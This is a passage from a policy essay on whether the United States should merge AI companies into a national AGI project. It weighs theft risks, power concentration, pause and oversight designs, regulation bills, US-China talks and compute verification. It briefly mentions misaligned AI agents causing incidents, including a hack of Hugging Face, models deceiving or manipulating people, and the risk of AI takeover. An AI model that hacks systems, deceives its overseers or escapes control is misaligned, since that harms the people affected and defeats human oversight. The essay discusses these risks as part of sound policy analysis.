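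Even a government with a long lead might not use it to slow down. Forethought points out that a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. Earlier races support this, since neither the Manhattan Project nor the American missile build-up slowed when the rival turned out to be far behind. The difficulty also appears in Aschenbrenner's own example, in which leaders are considering a three-month delay when they hear that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead with it. He leaves open what they should do.

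The size of the lead also depends on what one measures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American lead in AI research at only a few months, but estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, an advantage of several years. Parrack concludes that the country has enough of a lead to run AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies use for it, while still using its existing models. That would give up some of the lead for safety without merging the companies. But the advantage in computing power depends partly on export controls, which the United States has been relaxing.

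### Can companies protect their models from theft?

A lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed case that companies can't prevent such copying. Harris and Harris, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and people who build data centres. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

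One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws in the company's systems. The first gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy them out unnoticed. He said the company had left both unfixed for months. A spy might not need the weights. Researchers also told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

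Data centres are also vulnerable. Harris and Harris describe an attack that would cost about $20,000 and could shut down a multibillion-dollar site for six months. Protection against it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. But other weaknesses are built into the sites, and teams studying the problem had provisionally concluded that an existing data centre could not be made secure against a determined state.

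Companies have a weak incentive to improve security. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it may fall behind, while much of the harm from a theft falls on the rest of the country. A government can vet staff more thoroughly and knows more about foreign spies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that concluded companies may be unable to stop theft by a well-resourced state without government help.

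Most of the evidence in *America's Superintelligence Project* comes from anonymous interviews, and many passages are blacked out, so outsiders can't check it. It also dates from April 2025, and companies may have improved since. Even if it is all correct, it shows only that companies need the government's help, not that the government should take over. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to test the companies' defences and officials to brief the companies regularly on threats. Neither measure requires a national project, as they acknowledge.

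Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects merging the projects to help more against terrorists and weak states than against China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to use them.

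Harris and Harris pair their security argument with a plan that would also increase the danger of a race. They say that defences alone could not protect the project, so it should include operations to disrupt Chinese AI development from the start. They expect China to notice the project's enormous electricity use and speed up its own work. In their view, China would sabotage even a private American project once that project neared superintelligence, so refraining from sabotage would gain the United States little. That may be true near the end of a race, but attacking from the start would remove any chance of avoiding one.

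Harris and Harris take loss of control seriously. Among 12 current and former researchers at leading laboratories, typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ranged from 10% to 80%. Harris and Harris would have the project build only the narrowest tools that could give the United States a lasting advantage until it could control anything broader. They also want the country to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all.

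### One project or several?

Merging American companies into a government project would end most of the racing between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit could be smaller than it looks, because regulation can also restrain companies and competition sometimes makes them more careful. Rivals have reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. After a merger, fewer people outside the project would have both the skill to find its mistakes and a motive to expose them.

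A public project should be able to pause development more easily than a company, because it would not lose customers to a competitor, but this advantage depends on who funds it. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and thought a superintelligence project would cost significantly more each year. They suggest attracting private investors with a share of the profits from selling the project's models. The project would then have investors waiting for its next product, as the companies do now, which could make it harder to pause.

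The sharpest disagreement is about power. Aschenbrenner thinks it reckless to let a company's chief executive command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that governments already control weapons that could destroy their own societies, and that constitutions, courts and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders have long kept those governments in check. He adds that nobody tries to limit the state's nuclear power by giving private companies their own arsenals. Forethought worries that a single project would work so closely with the president that the two would stop being separate centres of power. Laws could require the project to share its technology and limit its activities, but a sufficiently powerful project might ignore those laws. Competition between companies doesn't rely on promises in the same way, because each company has its own reasons to resist a rival that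 tries to dominate.

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. It holds this view with little confidence, but thinks anyone very confident of the opposite is mistaken. It would reconsider if several projects proved impossible to secure, if regulation couldn't restrain companies, or if China turned out not to speed up in response.

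The answer also depends on how likely AI is to take over. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a fifth but added five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship (the numbers are invented). For someone who put the risk of an AI takeover at 10%, the merger would remove two points of takeover risk and add five of dictatorship risk, but for someone who put it at 50%, it would remove ten and add five. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and doubts that a merger would reduce it much because it expects the race with China to intensify.

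Intermediate arrangements are also possible. A central body could run only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then pass its models to several companies to adapt and sell. Or several companies could keep building their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either system matters more than the number of projects.

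R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both nationalisation and partial public ownership. It argues that officials would choose which companies and ideas succeeded, that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers, and that governments could use their stakes to control what AI models tell people. For example, it notes that the Trump administration used special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

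R Street is mainly responding to proposals for public shareholdings, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a 50% stake in large AI companies, and it does not discuss loss of control. It warns that state control would slow innovation, which people who fear AI is moving too fast might welcome, provided other countries slowed down too. But its account of how regulators behave matters for safety. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the US airline regulator in the late 1970s, observed that officials responsible for an industry's performance come to protect the companies they depend on. Officials who depended on a single AI project would be under even more pressure to protect it.

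### What have companies done on their own?

Supporters of state control can point to much in the companies' record. Aschenbrenner notes that the special arrangements meant to keep AI companies responsible collapsed at their first test. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many insiders told Harris and Harris that they did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceiving people. In several incidents in 2026, misaligned AI agents caused trouble outside tests, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

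In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow that research deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

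This is strong evidence for the first half of Aschenbrenner's argument, because people with a financial interest in their companies' success said that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. It doesn't support the second half. The signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down and said that countries are under the same pressure as companies. A national project would still have foreign rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing tools for slowing down before the government got involved.

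### Could the project be civilian?

A national project could be public and civilian. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose modelling it on the Apollo programme. Martell had been the Defense Department's first Chief Digital and AI Officer. Apollo was public and civilian, and by their estimate it and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, or $100 billion today. Their programme would pay for safety research, energy, shared data and uses of AI in schools and hospitals. They fear that a secret military project would provoke the militarised race that the United States wants to avoid. They also call it dangerous and misguided to think of AGI as a weapon that wins by merely existing.

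Apollo was also a race with the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy had set a deadline. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA then flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met the deadline. A civilian agency in a race can evidently cut its safety margins too. NASA was able to stop once the danger was undeniable, but an AI project might not get a second chance after its first serious accident.

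A group of countries could own the project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and Forethought discusses Intelsat as a model in an interview about the series. Intelsat, founded in 1964 under American leadership, let countries jointly own communications satellites. The model appeals because members would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Joint ownership would reassure the countries that joined, but if China stayed outside, it might see little difference between a Western coalition and an American project.

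### A design with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a national project, but proposes seven features that would make one safer. Most correspond to the conditions that distinguished safe military programmes from dangerous ones.

| Feature | What it would do | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require reports at fixed intervals and whenever a listed dangerous ability appears; give staff a formal way to object | Protects dissent |
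| Pause protocols | Let any engineer stop a training run; require evidence of safety at set checkpoints | Gives power to stop; stages deployment |
| Board oversight | Give civilian experts a legal veto over major steps | Creates an independent authority |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check that staff follow the rules and another estimate the chance of disaster | Supports the independent authority |
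| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises, separately from the people building AI | Reduces false reasons to hurry |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that other countries keep an agreement | Makes it less risky to stop |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how far they can speed up the work | Stages deployment |

The checkpoints most closely resemble the Navy's practice of building a full-size reactor on land before sending one to sea. Engineers would have to present a safety case before and after the main training run, before anyone in the project used the model, and each time the model got access to new systems. The board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. If it had five members, like the board that advises on the safety of nuclear weapons facilities, and needed a two-thirds vote, any two members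 could block a model.

The AI board's votes would be binding, unlike the nuclear board's advice. Its independence would depend on who could dismiss its members. Long fixed terms, like that of the director of Naval Reactors, would help, but a president who could replace members at will could probably get the vote he wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that fear of a rival might affect how much risk the members accepted, even though their job would be to judge only technical safety.

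The procedure for an emergency stop is clever, but it depends on one designated person. That person would carry out the order to halt a training run and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Because the data centre would have no outside connection, even an order from the president would go through them. The project would therefore need at least one deputy who was always available.

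The geopolitics division would be separate from the engineers so that the engineers could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the division in the Defense Department, which might have its own reasons to exaggerate, as the Air Force had during the supposed missile gap. It might be safer if the division also reported to the board.

The plan for automated research would set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours checking it. A project with 20 reviewers would then need at least 600 or have to leave most of the work unchecked.

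On paper, the design provides an independent authority, the power to stop, protected dissent and staged deployment. No AI company is known to have all four. But a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for years, until its engineers could write a full safety case for much more advanced AI. A government that started the project to beat China would be tempted to weaken the rules or not adopt them at all. Harris and Harris, who put more weight on speed, also want several leaders to approve dangerous training runs, but say the process must be fast.

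### Brakes without a national project

The government could impose many of the same restraints on private companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait of this kind on itself.

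A fixed wait would slow automated research most when it was moving fastest, which is when people would most need time. If a new generation of AI took 12 months to build, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter. If it took six weeks, the same wait would make the cycle three times as long. The rule's weakness is the phrase "much stronger", because a company could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggered the wait, unless evaluators measured progress over the whole series.

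Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan got a cool reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The criticism has some merit, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and a wait that applies to everyone tends to preserve the existing order. But the wait would mostly restrict companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

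Others object that slowing American companies would let China win. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and can steal American methods. If American models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This argument holds only while China is behind, because a Chinese laboratory that caught up would gain less from copying and could advance on its own.

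Congress is considering similar measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The liability rule would give companies an incentive to look for faults, an incentive that military contractors partly lack.

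Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass a law, though the White House might resist. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

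These proposals would let the state stop a model without giving it a model of its own to protect. That removes one conflict of interest, but the armed forces would remain important customers of AI companies. The laws would be much weaker if the military could exempt the systems it wanted most. Evaluators would also need the right to examine models that companies built for secret use.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

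An American law can't restrain China, so the two governments would have to agree on limits. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

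The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that no written statement after the talks included this. An unwritten promise is easy to deny or reinterpret. Human involvement is also a weak safeguard, since crews were involved in the decisions when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq. Neither side has announced anything that would limit how fast it trains more powerful AI.

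The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an AI agent entered a Chinese military network by mistake, a quick explanation could keep China from treating it as an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse would want something similar if an American project had to stop because of a danger. The government would tell China that it had paused, ideally with proof of what had gone wrong, and propose talks on a treaty. If China could not confirm the pause, it might speed up instead.

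No national security professional Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. But the United States and the Soviet Union reached several arms agreements while deeply distrusting each other. Harris and Harris would themselves consider an agreement that technology could enforce without trust.

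### What would inspectors have to detect?

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell power station fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an AI data centre offers no such physical trace. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and, a few hours later, to train a forbidden model. Inspectors checking compliance with a mutual limit would have to find every large group of chips, then establish what each was being used for.

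The first task is easier because large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could compare the number of chips they found with the number that factories had made. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^27 calculations, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. A secret site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in under ten months. One with 10,000 chips would need about eight years, so inspectors could concentrate on large sites.

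Better training methods would gradually undermine that limit. If researchers found a way to train ten times as efficiently, the site with 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in under ten months while technically complying with the treaty. The two sides would have to lower the limit as methods improved, although each would want to keep its best methods secret. A country could also spread a training run over many small sites, so inspectors would have to look for unusually heavy data traffic between them.

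A limit on automated research would be even harder to check. Parrack's proposal would restrict the computing power companies use for research but let them keep selling AI services. An AI agent that writes software for a bank and one that writes software to train its successor place similar demands on a chip, so inspectors would need records of what the agents had worked on. Those records would contain trade secrets and possibly military secrets.

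Engineers might solve part of this problem by building the checks into the chips. One design would make a chip stop working unless it had a current licence, and another would prevent chips from joining into very large groups. A more flexible version, called a FlexHEG, would enforce whatever rules the two sides had agreed on by refusing forbidden tasks, so inspectors might not have to read the work itself. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that a good prototype would take about 18 months of concentrated work, and another, from a RAND study, that chip controls would take several years to develop and introduce. Both sides would also have to add the devices to the chips they already own, or count those chips and monitor them another way.

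Rivals can work together on verification before they trust each other. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a treaty that limited the size of tests. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1974, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990, after both sides had agreed on how to verify it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes putting an American verification project in a national laboratory, outside the secret AGI project, so that foreign scientists could take part.
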